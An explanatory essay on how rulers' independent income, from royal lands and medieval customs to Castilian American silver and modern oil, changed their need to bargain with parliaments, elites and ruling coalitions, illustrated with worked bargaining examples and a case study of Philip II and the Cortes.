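# Rulers' independent income and the consent of elites and parliaments

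## Why did rulers need consent to raise money?

In medieval and early modern Europe, a ruler who wanted more money than his own property brought in usually had to ask an assembly that represented the realm, such as the English Parliament, the Cortes of Castile or the estates of the German and Austrian principalities. The nobles, clergy and townsmen who sat there often wanted something in return. Many scholars have drawn from this history the general rule that rulers share power while they need other people's money and stop once they have enough of their own. Political scientists now apply the rule to oil monarchies, and it raises the question of whether a government that one day drew its income and labour from artificial intelligence would still share power.

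### What a king lived on

In a 1918 lecture on the crisis of the tax state, published in Russian as Schumpeter (2025), *Кризис налогового государства. Социология империализмов*, Joseph Schumpeter described the income of a fourteenth- or fifteenth-century prince. Most of it came from the prince's own lands, where peasants owed him dues as their landlord. He also earned money from his law courts and from his rights to strike coin, charge for markets, levy customs, take income from mines and make Jewish communities pay for his protection. Vassals, who held land from him in return for service, gave him customary gifts. The Church contributed as well, though it and the prince quarrelled over how much. The prince had no general right to tax. Towns paid taxes, but as a rule free men and dependent nobles did not.

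The prince could not claim more because his position did not differ in kind from that of his nobles, who also held lands and privileges in their own right. He was only the first among equals. In Schumpeter's account, nobody yet separated the ruler's public business from his private business, and a prince's talk of the common good meant about as much as a modern factory owner's. Wars were the prince's own, fought against his own enemies, so he paid for them himself, except where vassals owed him military service.

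In England the same expectation became a maxim, that the king should "live of his own". It appears in the *Ordinances of 1311*, reforms that a committee of lords and bishops forced on Edward II. The Ordinances directed that customs and all other royal income go to the exchequer, the king's treasury, so that he could live of his own without seizing more supplies than custom allowed. In another clause, which the Ames Foundation at Harvard Law School prints in translation, the committee complained that grants had left the crown "abased and ruined". The maxim therefore required the king both to leave his subjects' goods alone and to stop giving away his own. It was also less ancient than it sounds. According to CRC Press, which publishes a history of the English royal lands, the idea that a permanent royal estate should keep the king solvent took hold only late in the building of that estate.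 By 1311 English kings had been taxing their subjects for generations, so the maxim is better read as a demand on them than as a description of how they had lived.

### Why anything more needed consent

Any tax on top of this customary income was extraordinary, and lawyers held that free people had to agree to it because it took their property. The medieval historian Harriss, in *War and the emergence of the English parliament, 1297-1360*, traced the English rules to a doctrine of "necessity" that lawyers of the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries drew from Roman and church law. If a danger threatened the safety of the whole kingdom, the ruler could demand a tax and his subjects had a duty to pay. But someone had to accept on the realm's behalf that there was an emergency, the ruler could ask for money only for the purpose he had named, and his subjects still had to assent to the tax. In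 1297, after Edward I had taxed and requisitioned heavily for his wars, his barons opposed him and won a royal charter, the *Confirmatio cartarum*, which required such levies to have common assent and serve the common profit.

Once the king had shown that the danger was real, the Commons, the representatives of the shires and towns, were obliged to grant the tax, so their assent was not a free choice. Here Harriss disagreed with historians who had pictured Edward III selling off royal powers to pay for the Hundred Years' War with France. The Commons could attach conditions, but these bound the king only as far as he chose to accept them. In the later Middle Ages the Commons almost never defeated a plea of necessity. When they refused a direct tax in 1376, they could point to a truce, and they softened the refusal by renewing the tax on wool exports.

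The economic historian Drelichman, in *European State Finance (1348 to 1700)*, describes something similar in Castile, where the Cortes had come to consist of representatives of eighteen cities. Refusing to renew the existing taxes would have counted as rebellion, but the Cortes could refuse an increase, delay it or ask for concessions in return. This matters for the argument about silver and oil because the assembly could bargain only over the extra money the king wanted, not over his whole income.

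The other reason kings needed consent was that they had few officials and relied on the people who voted a tax, or their neighbours, to assess and collect it. Members of the English Commons had to be able to deliver what they granted, and in 1339 they asked to consult their constituents before agreeing because they feared opposition at home. Harriss thought this threat of resistance in the shires strengthened their bargaining position more than any right of refusal did. Castilian cities divided the direct taxes among themselves and collected their shares however they liked. Many did the same with the sales tax, for which the Cortes negotiated a yearly lump sum.

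In 1573 Philip II asked the Cortes to triple that lump sum. When they balked, he threatened to cancel the arrangement and collect the tax himself at its full legal rate of 10 percent, which nobody had ever paid. The Cortes knew he did not have the men to collect it and did not give in. The talks lasted into 1575 and helped cause that year's royal bankruptcy. The two sides agreed to double the sum, too late to prevent the default, and two years later the Cortes persuaded him to reduce it slightly.

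French kings faced the same practical problem, with a different result. They might persuade a central assembly that a war justified a tax, but they still had to bargain for the money region by region, and local assemblies held out for exemptions and control over the spending. Harriss noted that by the end of the fourteenth century the central assembly had declined as a body that gave assent. The need for consent did not by itself produce a strong parliament, though having to get that consent in one place helped.

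### War outgrew the royal estate

Armies became expensive when rulers had to hire them. Fiefs, the lands vassals held in return for service, had long since become hereditary in practice, and their holders had come to see themselves as independent owners with little interest in fighting for someone else. They turned out reluctantly, performed badly and were too few, so princes hired soldiers for wages. Princes also paid nobles to serve at court, which was very expensive but turned unruly country lords into loyal courtiers and officers. Schumpeter acknowledged that Austrian princes had also managed their lands badly, but he did not think better management could have saved them.

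Schumpeter's figures for the years around 1500 show why rulers needed consent to raise money. The Habsburgs drew 300,000 guilders a year from their hereditary lands, far more than the great princes of the Empire: the archbishop of Cologne had 110,000 and the elector of Brandenburg 40,000. Yet 300,000 guilders would keep only 6,000 foot soldiers, or 2,500 horsemen, for a year. At that rate of 50 guilders per foot soldier, Brandenburg's entire income would have paid for 800 men. Schumpeter reckoned that the Ottoman sultan could send 250,000 men at any time. That number seems to reflect alarm more than a count of troops, but even a much smaller Ottoman army would have far outnumbered the force the Habsburgs could pay for from their own lands.

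The pressure came earlier in England, where representative assemblies granted fourteen direct taxes between 1297 and 1337, nearly all for war with Scotland. The war with France that followed made such taxes almost continuous. Moore (2023), in *The 'resource curse' of Mediaeval English state finance, C.1155–1453* (the "curse" is an excess of archives), reports that historians now describe the change as a move from a "demesne state", which lived on royal estates and rights, to a tax state, driven mainly by competition with France. Spanish kings went furthest in spending on war. Drelichman puts military spending at more than 90 percent of their total spending, and the Armada that Philip II sent against England in 1588 cost two years' revenue. Karaman and Pamuk compiled data for Europe's leading states and found strong support for the view that wars between states increased revenue.

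A prince who ran short of money borrowed first. When nobody would lend him any more, he "turned begging to the estates", as Mises Wire's *Schumpeter Explains the Origins of the Modern Tax State* quotes Schumpeter in English. He admitted that he had no right to demand money, promised that a grant would not damage the estates' rights, and swore never to ask again. He also argued that a war against the Turks was a common need and no longer his private affair. The estates granted the money but took precautions. At first a grant bound only those who had voted for it, so a lord who rode away before the vote owed nothing. The estates often sent the money to its purpose through their own agents, and they resisted the prince's interference in how they raised it. By the later sixteenth century they ran their own tax administrations, and the estates of Styria and Carinthia were spending money on education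 as well as war.

Assemblies elsewhere also used the king's requests for money to win concessions. The English Commons presented grievances alongside their grants, and by 1360 they had won strict rules for royal agents who requisitioned supplies, some relief from direct taxes during truces, and the right to approve the wool tax. In 1591 the Cortes of Castile agreed to a large new excise to rebuild the fleet after the Armada, but only once it had gained some control over how the king spent the money. Within ten years he had packed the commission that supervised the spending with his own men.

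Schumpeter thought that granting taxes could eventually weaken the estates. Once they conceded that the war was a common need, they had accepted a reason for taxation that written guarantees could not limit. Their grants created a public treasury, and their officials staffed it. Princes then fought the estates for control of this administration and, outside England, mostly won. In his account, princes' poverty first gave the estates power but also led to the administration that princes later used to govern without them. This suggests that assemblies do not always gain when rulers are poor, though his evidence came largely from Germany and Austria, and he was sketching a type of development rather than testing one.

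### Whose consent?

A ruler might have to satisfy other groups besides an assembly. Merchants, bankers, great landowners and, today, company owners can hold money he needs without having a seat in government. A ruler could also make a deal with one group at another's expense, as Edward III did with the wool tax. In 1338 he doubled the tax on exported wool to 40 shillings a sack by agreement with a group of merchants, who lent him money and received a monopoly of the export trade. The merchants passed the tax on by paying growers less for their wool. The Commons realized that the growers were bearing the tax and insisted, successfully from 1351, that only Parliament could grant it.

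The third group is the ruling coalition, the inner circle whose support keeps a ruler in power. Its members can remove him even if he has a full treasury and an obedient assembly. They may contribute no money, or even cost him money, like the nobles on the payroll at a Habsburg court. Castilian kings managed their coalitions by sharing out the chief offices among rival families and posting nobles to distant commands. English kings were less successful. In 1327 Queen Isabella and a party of magnates took the throne from Edward II, on whom the lords had earlier imposed the Ordinances.

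### Income that needs nobody's vote

Independent revenue is income that a ruler can collect and spend without the agreement of an assembly or of the elites who would otherwise pay. By this definition medieval kings always had some, since their own lands and courts provided it, but after they began hiring soldiers it was seldom enough. Later rulers found other sources:

- Minerals: the ruler takes a share of what miners dig up, as the kings of Castile took a fifth of the American silver that reached Seville.
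- Tolls: he charges for passage through a place he controls, as the kings of Denmark charged ships sailing between the North Sea and the Baltic.
- Confiscations: he seizes property, as Henry VII of England did with the estates of rich subjects he declared traitors, and Henry VIII with the lands of the Church.
- Monopolies: he reserves a trade for himself, as the Castilian crown did with tobacco and with the stamped paper that official documents required.
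- Foreign subsidies: another government pays him, usually for an alliance or for troops.

Minerals and tolls come closest to pure rent, which is income from controlling a scarce resource or passage, beyond the cost of providing it. Foreigners often pay much of this income. A confiscation of land happens once, and its value to the king depends on whether he keeps the land or sells it. Subjects pay for a monopoly through higher prices, so it resembles a tax imposed without a vote. A foreign subsidy lasts only as long as the foreign payer is willing to continue it.

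The claim is that when a ruler's independent revenue grows enough to replace the money he would have had to request, he will concede less to the people who used to constrain him, and may stop consulting them, because their refusal no longer hurts him. Large, sudden windfalls, such as a silver or oil discovery, provide the best tests because the ruler did not have to become strong first to get them.

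There are good reasons to doubt that independent income freed rulers from their assemblies. Assemblies weakened in much of Europe during the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, including places without silver or tolls, so a ruler who gained such income and then ignored his assembly may only have done what his neighbours were doing anyway. A king with a new silver mine might also fight a bigger war and then ask the cities for more money than before. And if Harriss is right that the Commons could haggle over a proven need but not veto it, a windfall would have spared an English king little more than the haggling.

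Henriques and Palma (2021), in *Comparative European institutions and the Little Divergence, 1385-1800*, point out that besides raising money, rulers summoned parliaments to pass laws that subjects had asked for and to settle dynastic questions. They argue that no European ruler around 1500 could simply impose his will, because contracts, property rights and established privileges limited him as well as parliaments did. A king rich enough not to ask his nobles for money still needed judges, officers and soldiers, and some of these would have been the same nobles.

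## How does independent income change a ruler's bargaining position?

A ruler with independent revenue needs less money from the people he asks and suffers less if they refuse. His bargaining position depends on his outside option, which is what he would have if the talks failed, and on theirs. The side with the worse outside option has less leverage, meaning less power to win concessions by threatening to withhold something.

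### Bargaining over a grant

Suppose a ruler can usefully spend up to 100 units of money a year, and each unit he spends is worth 1.5 to him because he badly wants to win a war. His own mines, tolls and lands bring in y units. An assembly of nobles and townsmen can grant him the remaining 100 − y. In return, its members want concessions, such as confirmation of their privileges or a say in how he spends the money. Assume that a concession hurts the ruler as much as it benefits them, so one number measures both.

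If taxpayers give the ruler a grant of G in return for concessions that both sides value at C, and the money is worth 1.5 times as much to him as to them, he gains 1.5G − C and they gain C − G. Their combined gain is 0.5G, whatever the concessions are. If they split it equally, each side gains 0.25G, so C = 1.25G, which covers the grant plus the taxpayers' share of the gain.

In this example, a ruler needs 100 in revenue and concedes 1.25 for each unit he requests from elites or parliament. If he has no income of his own, he requests 100 and concedes 125. If he has 29, he requests 71 and concedes 88.75, and if he has 100, he requests and concedes nothing. The 29 comes from Castile, where American silver at one point supplied about 29 percent of royal revenue. An income of that size reduces his concessions but does not end them.

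Now suppose the ruler borrows, starts the war and asks the assembly for the 71 only once his army is in the field. If the assembly refuses, the unpaid army goes home, the enemy plunders the countryside and the taxpayers lose 60. Their outside option has dropped from 0 to −60. An agreement is now worth 35.5 + 60 = 95.5 to the two sides together, or 47.75 each. The taxpayers end up at −60 + 47.75 = −12.25, paying 71 and receiving concessions worth 58.75. The war has made them worse off, but they vote the money because they would lose more by refusing.

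| Ruler's own income | Grant he asks for | Concessions if he asks first | Concessions if he borrows and starts the war first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 125 | 95 |
| 29 | 71 | 88.75 | 58.75 |
| 76 | 24 | 30 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Borrowing first reduces this ruler's concessions by 30, as much as another 24 of independent revenue would have. Castilian kings had silver and also borrowed heavily, so their dealings with the Cortes reflect both effects.

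The manoeuvre works only if a refusal would hurt the taxpayers more than the ruler. If he too would lose 60 in a defeat, the two threats cancel out and he concedes 88.75 again. If he would lose 100, because he might be deposed, he concedes 108.75. Schumpeter's princes, who went to the estates once nobody would lend to them, were probably closer to this weaker position.

### What the numbers leave out

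The example assumes the ruler's spending stays at 100. If a silver strike tempts him into a bigger war and he wants to spend 129, he needs 100 from the assembly even with 29 of his own, and he concedes 125.

It also treats every unit of money as equally useful, although a ruler would normally pay first for what he needs most. Suppose the first 50 units are worth 2 each to him, because they stop his garrisons from mutinying, and the last 50 are worth only 1 each. With no income of his own, he still concedes 125. With 50 of his own, he can pay the garrisons without a grant. Any further money would be worth no more to him than it costs the taxpayers, so neither side can gain from a deal and he has no reason to call the assembly. Partial income can therefore end the bargaining if it covers the urgent spending.

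The equal split is an assumption too. The side that can hold out longer usually gets more, and independent income helps a ruler hold out. If an income of 29 let him take three quarters of the gain, he would concede about 80 instead of 88.75.

The example does not explain why the taxpayers can refuse. It treats the assembly as one person, when a ruler might be able to bribe only some of its members. It also assumes that the ruler keeps his promises and that nobody tries to replace him. It counts only money, although a ruler may also need the elites' soldiers. Economists and political scientists have built theories around most of these points.

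### Why taxpayers can refuse

Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, argued that the more easily taxpayers can move their wealth out of a ruler's reach, the better the terms they get from him. Suppose a ruler levies 20 percent on land worth 100 and on merchants' money worth 100. The land yields 20 whatever its owners think of him. If the merchants send half their money abroad, he collects only 10 from them. He can get more by offering them policies they like, such as a port free of tolls or peace with their customers, so that they keep their money in the country.

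The history of parliaments in western Europe prompted Bates and Lien's model. They concluded that a government's need for revenue lets particular groups of private owners gain control over policy, but the model does not imply that a whole people gains a voice. They saw both the origins and the limits of political democracy in this result.

Merchants can still leave a ruler who has independent revenue, but their threat to do so is weaker. If he gets 90 percent of his income from a mine and 10 percent from merchants, he loses only a tenth of it when they go. The mine cannot be moved. He may need foreign engineers and buyers, who can bargain with him but are unlikely to ask for a parliament.

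In her 1988 book *Of Rule and Revenue*, the political scientist Levi argued more broadly that rulers try to extract as much revenue as they can, but must balance this against their subjects' willingness to comply. Force alone is an expensive way to collect taxes. She called much compliance quasi-voluntary, meaning that people choose to pay because they think they get something in return and believe that others are paying too, though they know the ruler can punish them if they do not. Concessions help produce such compliance, and rulers have most reason to offer them to large taxpayers. How much a ruler must concede depends on his bargaining power relative to theirs. Levi argued that English monarchs, whose position was weaker, made concessions that French monarchs did not have to make.

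Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, rejects this account of England. She argues that England was the most centralized state in Europe before Parliament formed, and that its kings compelled people to attend. Lords who stayed away without written leave faced penalties. The king ordered towns and counties to send representatives with full power to bind the people at home. Those people also had to pay for their representatives, and a knight could cost double the daily wage for military service. In her account, nobles took an interest in Parliament because the crown could tax them there. Where nobles escaped taxation, as in much of continental Europe, they had little reason to defend their assemblies, which withered.

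This is a serious objection to the idea that weak kings produce strong parliaments. It applies less to the argument about windfalls, because Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining can matter once a representative institution is working, and most rulers who gained silver or tolls already faced an established assembly. Her account suggests another way a windfall could weaken an assembly. A ruler who no longer needed to tax his nobles might exempt them, and they would then lose interest in the body that set the taxes. But on her account poverty does not guarantee power-sharing, because a poor ruler who cannot compel his nobles should end up with local haggling and no effective parliament.

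### Money that does not depend on a working population

In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith ask what leaders do when the population might revolt. They argue that a leader with a small ruling coalition can keep its members loyal with private rewards such as contracts, offices and money. If the coalition is large, each member's share of these rewards would be too small, so the leader relies more on public goods, which benefit everyone.

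People outside a small coalition get only public goods, so they may want a revolution that would widen the coalition. The leader can respond by providing more public goods to reduce their discontent. He can also take away public goods that help them organize, such as a free press, freedom of assembly and open information about the government. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these coordination goods.

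People also use these goods to do business, so suppressing them makes the economy less productive. Suppose that banning newspapers and meetings cuts economic activity and tax revenue by a fifth. A ruler who lives on 100 in taxes loses 20, while one who gets 80 from oil and 20 from taxes loses only 4. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the term "free resources" for income that depends little on citizens' work, such as oil rents and foreign aid. A leader with such income can repress citizens to a degree that would ruin a leader who lived on taxes.

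A leader who uses a windfall to control the public by suppressing newspapers also deprives his own coalition of them, so he has to compensate its members with more private rewards. Members then have more to lose from exclusion and become more loyal. They are also more willing to see the coalition shrink, since fewer people would then share the rewards. The windfall can therefore also reduce the number of insiders the leader has to satisfy. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* sets out the formal model.

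The argument applies mainly to leaders whose coalitions are already small. A leader who needs the votes of half the population cannot keep them with private rewards, even with oil revenue. In the data, extra non-tax revenue lowered the risk of losing office for leaders of small coalitions but had no detectable effect for leaders of large ones.

### Buying off rivals one at a time

*Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) explains how rulers who plunder their countries can stay in power even when nearly all their subjects would gain by removing them. Removing such a ruler requires cooperation, and he can break it by punishing whoever proposes it and rewarding those whose help the proposer needs.

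Suppose farmers and traders each pay the ruler 40 a year, and neither group can remove him alone. Together they could, and each would save its 40. If the traders propose removing him, the ruler offers to drop the farmers' tax and pay them 10 as well. The farmers gain 50 by staying loyal and 40 by joining, so they stay loyal, and the traders alone face a punitive tax. The traders expect this and never make the proposal, so the ruler keeps collecting 80 a year without having to pay the 10.

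The ruler only has to be able to pay the bribe. A ruler who depends on taxes would collect nothing from the farmers during the crisis, and perhaps nothing from the traders, so he could promise only what he hoped to seize from people already resisting him. A ruler with income from a mine or a foreign patron can pay at once, which is why Acemoglu and colleagues expect this kind of rule to be more common where rulers receive natural resource rents or foreign aid.

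A small independent income therefore matters much more than it did in the bargaining example, where 29 of independent revenue reduced the concessions by 29 percent. Here, 10 held in reserve protects 80. The strategy works only if the two groups cannot bind themselves to each other, which is why the economists confine their argument to societies with weak institutions. Farmers and traders who regularly meet and vote together in an assembly have a chance to agree on a common answer, so a ruler has a reason to stop calling the assembly even when its members have little money to refuse him.

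### Allies who can threaten to rebel

In the theories above, the ruler faces taxpayers or the public, whereas Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, looked at the ruling coalition. A dictator can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, and they try to deter him by threatening a coup. In some dictatorships they can still carry out the threat, but in others the leader has grown too strong. Svolik developed the argument in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012).

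Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, modelled why the threat to replace a ruler fails. Suppose that governing requires the support of people who hold 60 percent of the power in a country. A ruler who holds 10 percent himself recruits allies who hold another 50 percent. The people he leaves out hold the remaining 40 percent, so even with all their support, a rival needs another 20 percent from the ruler's allies, which is 40 percent of the power those allies hold.

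If the ruler's own share of power rises to 30 percent, he needs allies who hold only 30 percent. The rival still needs to win over allies who hold 20 percent, which is now two thirds of the allies' power. At 40 percent, all of the allies would have to defect, and at 60 percent the ruler could govern alone. In this model, an increase in his own power helps him in two ways. He shares the benefits of office with fewer people, and a larger proportion of them would have to turn against him at once.

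Independent revenue can increase the ruler's share. Boix and Svolik argue that a ruler who controls a single, easily extracted resource in one place can pay subordinates to do what allies used to do. Whether these subordinates can replace officers who have their own followings is a separate question.

The model also explains why dictators set up councils and legislatures. Allies often cannot tell whether the ruler is cheating them or there is less to share, so they have to threaten rebellion in every bad year, which is dangerous for everyone. A council that reviews the accounts lets them check his claims, so the coalition lasts longer. But the council helps only while the allies could still remove him if he ignored it.

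Stalin's treatment of the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's leading committee, is one of their examples. Before the purges of 1936–38, its members debated and decided the main questions under formal rules. The rules hardly changed afterwards, but Stalin now chose who attended, when they met and what they discussed. When his health declined and he was often away from Moscow, his associates resumed regular meetings, holding about 40 a year from 1950 to 1952. Stalin's dominance did not come from a windfall, so the case supports only the part of the theory about the balance of power.

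Boix and Svolik also tested the theory on dictatorships since 1950. A dictator with a highly diversified economy had about a 1 in 8 chance each year of creating a legislature, while one whose country exported a single product had a 1 in 28 chance. They found no significant link with oil exports, which is a problem for the theory because oil is the clearest example of income that a ruler can collect by himself. Export concentration is also a loose measure of a ruler's control, since a country that exports only coffee may depend on thousands of growers.

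Money can also make an elite look more powerful than it is. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) distinguish sharing spoils from sharing power. A ruler who pays his cousins large allowances shares spoils, but he shares power only if stopping the payments would hurt him, for example because the cousins control decisions, have their own troops or can rely on an independent enforcer. A windfall could easily raise the cousins' allowances while reducing their power.

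A rich ruler has good reason to give rivals spoils rather than power. Paine stresses that real power also gives rivals the means to overthrow the ruler, and cites early medieval France, where the kings were for centuries weaker than the strongest dukes. A poor ruler may have to accept that danger because he has nothing else to offer.

### A richer throne is a better prize

Independent revenue, such as oil income, goes to whoever holds the throne. A usurper who depends on taxes voted by an assembly must also win that assembly over. Independent income might therefore attract more coups, and the money that frees a ruler from parliament could make him less safe from his brother or his generals.

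The Boix and Svolik model gives a way to compare the two effects. An ally joins a rebellion if the challenger offers him more than a threshold, which is the share of allies who must defect multiplied by the sum of the ally's pay under the ruler and the punishment for a failed rebellion. If the share is 0.4, the pay is 1 and the punishment is 0.5, the threshold is 0.6, and an ally turns down an offer of 0.5.

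Now a windfall lets the ruler raise the ally's pay to 2, and the threshold rises to 1.0. But the challenger would control the same windfall after a successful coup, so he can also raise his offer by 1, to 1.5. The ally therefore joins him. The ruler's extra payment is worth less to the ally than the challenger's because the ally keeps it only if the coup fails.

The result changes if the ruler also spends part of the windfall to make himself harder to remove. If two thirds of the allies must now defect, the threshold rises to about 1.67, and the ally turns down the offer of 1.5. The outcome therefore depends on whether the money strengthens the ruler's hold on power faster than it raises the value of taking his place. Heavier punishment would also help him.

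Time in office may matter for the same reason. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith point out that a challenger cannot credibly promise to keep his supporters, since he may replace them once he has won. A ruler who has been in office for years has already chosen the people he wants to keep, and they know it. A new ruler is still choosing, so a windfall early in his reign should be more dangerous to him.

Independent revenue could free rulers from needing consent even if coups became more common. A coup by a general changes who collects the oil money but does not oblige the general to ask an assembly for it. Assemblies could therefore weaken while coups increased, so data on how long rulers last cannot show whether they shared power.

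### What to look for

If independent revenue really changes a ruler's position in these ways, historians and political scientists should find several things:

- Rulers call assemblies less often and concede less to them after a windfall, but only if their spending grows by less than their new income. A ruler whose silver pays for a quarter of his wars should still be bargaining for the rest.
- Rulers who borrow and go to war before they ask should get money on better terms than rulers who ask first, unless they have more to lose from defeat than their subjects do.
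- Merchants and others with movable wealth lose influence over policy when their taxes become a small part of the ruler's income. They may pay less tax and be quite content with the exchange.
- Payments to nobles, relatives and officers can rise while their control over decisions falls. A generous payroll is therefore poor evidence of power-sharing.
- Where the ruling coalition is already small, rulers tighten controls on the press and on public meetings, and the coalition shrinks further. A country where the government needs mass support should change much less.
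- Coups become more likely against a new or poorly guarded ruler and less likely against one who has had time to spend the money on his own security.

For all of these, the ruler's behaviour should change after the money arrives, and neighbouring rulers who received no windfall should not change in the same way at the same time.

A fall in income also tests the theories, because their predictions differ. In the bargaining example, a ruler whose income drops from 100 to 29 goes from conceding nothing to conceding 88.75, so he should call the assembly again and offer it a good deal. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith would likewise expect him to allow more freedom, because he now needs a productive population to tax. In the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues, the change could be abrupt, because rivals who kept quiet when he could always buy one of them off would find that he no longer can.

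Boix and Svolik's model gives less reason to expect an orderly return to power-sharing. The allies' threat to rebel becomes credible again as the ruler weakens, which should help restore it. But there is also less to share, and a sharp fall in the benefits of joint rule can break the bargain. If the two sides cannot agree on new terms, allies leave as soon as a better challenger appears, and leaders change often.

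The ruler may also have used the income to build an army or a tax administration that he still controls when the money runs out. Like Schumpeter's princes, he might then tax his subjects without their consent. If assemblies do not revive after the income falls, either something else had weakened them or the ruler had already used the income to gain more lasting power.

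## Did American silver free the kings of Castile from the Cortes?

Castile is a good place to test these predictions because its kings already had an assembly to bargain with when the silver arrived. In 1600 the pamphleteer Martín González de Cellorigo complained that Spain had neglected its own kingdoms for the gold and silver of the Indies. Drelichman and Voth (2008), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse in Early Modern Spain*, largely agree. They argue that American treasure let Charles V and Philip II wage wars on credit and ask the Cortes for the money afterwards. Their evidence is strong on the borrowing but weaker on the Cortes, which met more often while the silver was coming in and lapsed only after it had dwindled.

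### The royal fifth

The crown left mining to private adventurers. They could open mines where they liked as long as they shipped the metal through Seville and paid the king a flat 20 percent, the royal fifth. Large-scale production began in the late 1540s at Potosí, in what is now Bolivia. Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoy with the king's armed galleons, which kept pirates away and made it difficult to land silver without paying the fifth. Minerals counted as part of the royal domain, so the king could spend his share without asking the Cortes.

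Silver supplied about 15 percent of crown revenue in the third quarter of the sixteenth century and 20 to 25 percent later, while total revenue more than tripled. The share peaked at 29 percent in 1587–89. Drelichman and Voth compare this with the share of revenue that modern governments drew from oil and gas in 2000–03, which was 24 percent in Norway, 31 percent in Indonesia and 82 percent in Saudi Arabia. Castile was never a rentier state, meaning one that lives mainly on rents rather than on taxing its own people.

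The crown also received several taxes that the Church collected with the pope's permission and the Cortes did not vote on. In the second half of the sixteenth century, these taxes brought in another 13 to 18 percent of royal income. Together with silver, they put between 28 and 43 percent of it outside the Cortes' control.

The kings had also gained a good deal of freedom before any silver arrived. Ferdinand and Isabella, who ruled until 1516, staffed the royal councils with professional officials instead of great nobles. They appointed and dismissed high court judges at will, and Ferdinand won the right to nominate bishops when the Spanish Church had perhaps three times the crown's revenue. Drelichman and Voth regard the Cortes as the only real check left on the crown by the time the mines opened.

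### Aztec gold and the revolt of the cities

In 1519 Charles V, already king of Castile, won election as Holy Roman Emperor after outbidding Francis I of France for the electors' votes with a loan from the Fugger bank. He then needed a fleet to carry him to Germany to claim the crown. The Castilian cities objected because they expected to end up paying for his ambitions. Charles moved the Cortes to La Coruña, a remote port, and bribed or bullied the representatives into approving the voyage and a levy to pay for it.

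Several cities disowned their representatives and rebelled. Wealthy townsmen and minor nobles led the revolt, known as the Comunidades, which stopped the crown from collecting the levy. Charles went ahead anyway and paid for the fleet with the first gold his men had plundered from the Aztecs.

This is the closest Castile came to the simple story of a ruler using his own money to ignore a refusal. But the gold paid for only one voyage. Losing the revolt weakened the cities more, and Drelichman dates their reduced ability to resist the king from that defeat. He also notes that the Cortes regained their importance in emergencies, whenever the king needed a large tax increase.

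### Turning silver into debt

The king had to pay soldiers in Flanders and Italy all year, but the silver came with the fleets, which bad weather could delay or keep in harbour. He covered the gap with *asientos*, short-term loans from international bankers. Charles V borrowed mainly from the Fuggers and Welsers of Germany, who lent on his reputation alone. Philip II, who succeeded him in 1556, stopped payment on these loans in 1557 and again in 1560. Short-term lending resumed in full only in 1566, when several Genoese families entered the business.

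Genoese bankers lent to the king against both silver and taxes. A banker might advance 100,000 ducats, to be repaid from the next silver fleet. As security he took *juros*, mostly perpetual bonds whose interest was paid from a particular Castilian tax. If the king repaid on time, the banker returned the bonds. If the fleet did not arrive, he could sell them to investors to recover his money. The king then owed the banker nothing, but he had to pay interest on the bonds until he could afford to redeem them. A loan that the king had meant to repay in silver could thus become a long-term charge on his subjects' taxes.

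By 1598, the year Philip II died, the outstanding juros were worth seven times the crown's annual revenue. Henry VIII of England had owed about twice his annual revenue. Juros generally paid between 6 and 8 percent, and at 7 percent the interest on seven years' revenue would take 49 percent of the crown's income every year.

That was close to the limit set by the Cortes. They classified each tax as ordinary or extraordinary, and the king could issue juros only against the ordinary ones, which made up 55 percent of his income between 1555 and 1596. The cities also collected the taxes that paid the interest, and each town deducted what it owed to bondholders before it sent the rest to the king. According to Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2014), in *Debt policy under constraints*, this system made the bonds credible because the borrower did not control the money.

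Drelichman and Voth argue that without silver, Philip would have needed the consent of the Cortes before he went to war, because no Genoese banker would have lent on the chance that the Cortes might later agree to a tax. In their account, a sixteenth-century king could borrow by signing over a tax, as Philip did with juros, or he could borrow on trust, in which case bankers stopped lending at about two years' revenue. Steady silver shipments raised the limit on these unsecured loans because they made it likely that the king would have cash when the loan fell due.

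The argument is plausible, but it ties silver to a smaller part of the debt than the total of seven years' revenue suggests. Juros made up well over 80 percent of Castilian borrowing in the sixteenth century, and their interest came from taxes. Drelichman and Voth show that treasure imports and short-term borrowing rose almost in parallel under Charles V, but any two things that grow for forty years will look alike on a graph, whether or not they are connected. Drelichman writes in his own survey that the growing Castilian economy, not silver, serviced Charles's loans. The case for silver is stronger for Philip, whose bankers included terms about the fleets in their contracts.

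### The default of 1575

By the mid-1570s Philip was fighting the Dutch rebels, had recently paid for a naval campaign against the Ottomans, and had received three years of poor silver shipments. In September 1575 he suspended payment on 14.6 million ducats of asientos, about two years' revenue. He was also at odds with the Cortes over his demand to triple the lump sum the cities paid for the sales tax.

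Meanwhile several of Philip II's regiments in Flanders, unpaid for more than a year, sacked Antwerp, a city that had stayed loyal to him. The massacre turned the Flemish population against Spain, and the revolt spread. In Drelichman and Voth's account, this broke the resistance of the Cortes. The Cortes doubled the lump sum and added an extra levy spread over two years, but won few concessions and no control over how the king spent the money.

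Historians disagree about when the Cortes agreed to the doubling. Drelichman's later survey dates the agreement to 1575, just too late to prevent the default. *Philip II against the Cortes and the credit freeze of 1575-1577* (Chamley and Álvarez-Nogal 2016) dates it to late 1577, immediately before the bankers signed their settlement that December. The date matters because, if the later one is right, the default was part of the pressure on the cities to agree.

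Chamley and Álvarez-Nogal think that Philip stopped paying the Genoese in order to put pressure on the cities. The Genoese were so closely connected with Castilian lenders that the stop froze credit inside Castile. Commercial fairs stopped, banks failed and trade suffered, while the king gave the Genoese legal protection. An earlier draft, Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2015), states outright that his strategy was directed against the cities and not the bankers. The cities' fixed payment limited the juros he could issue, and he had reached that limit, so he needed them to pay more. As in the bargaining example, the ruler spent first and asked for the money afterwards.

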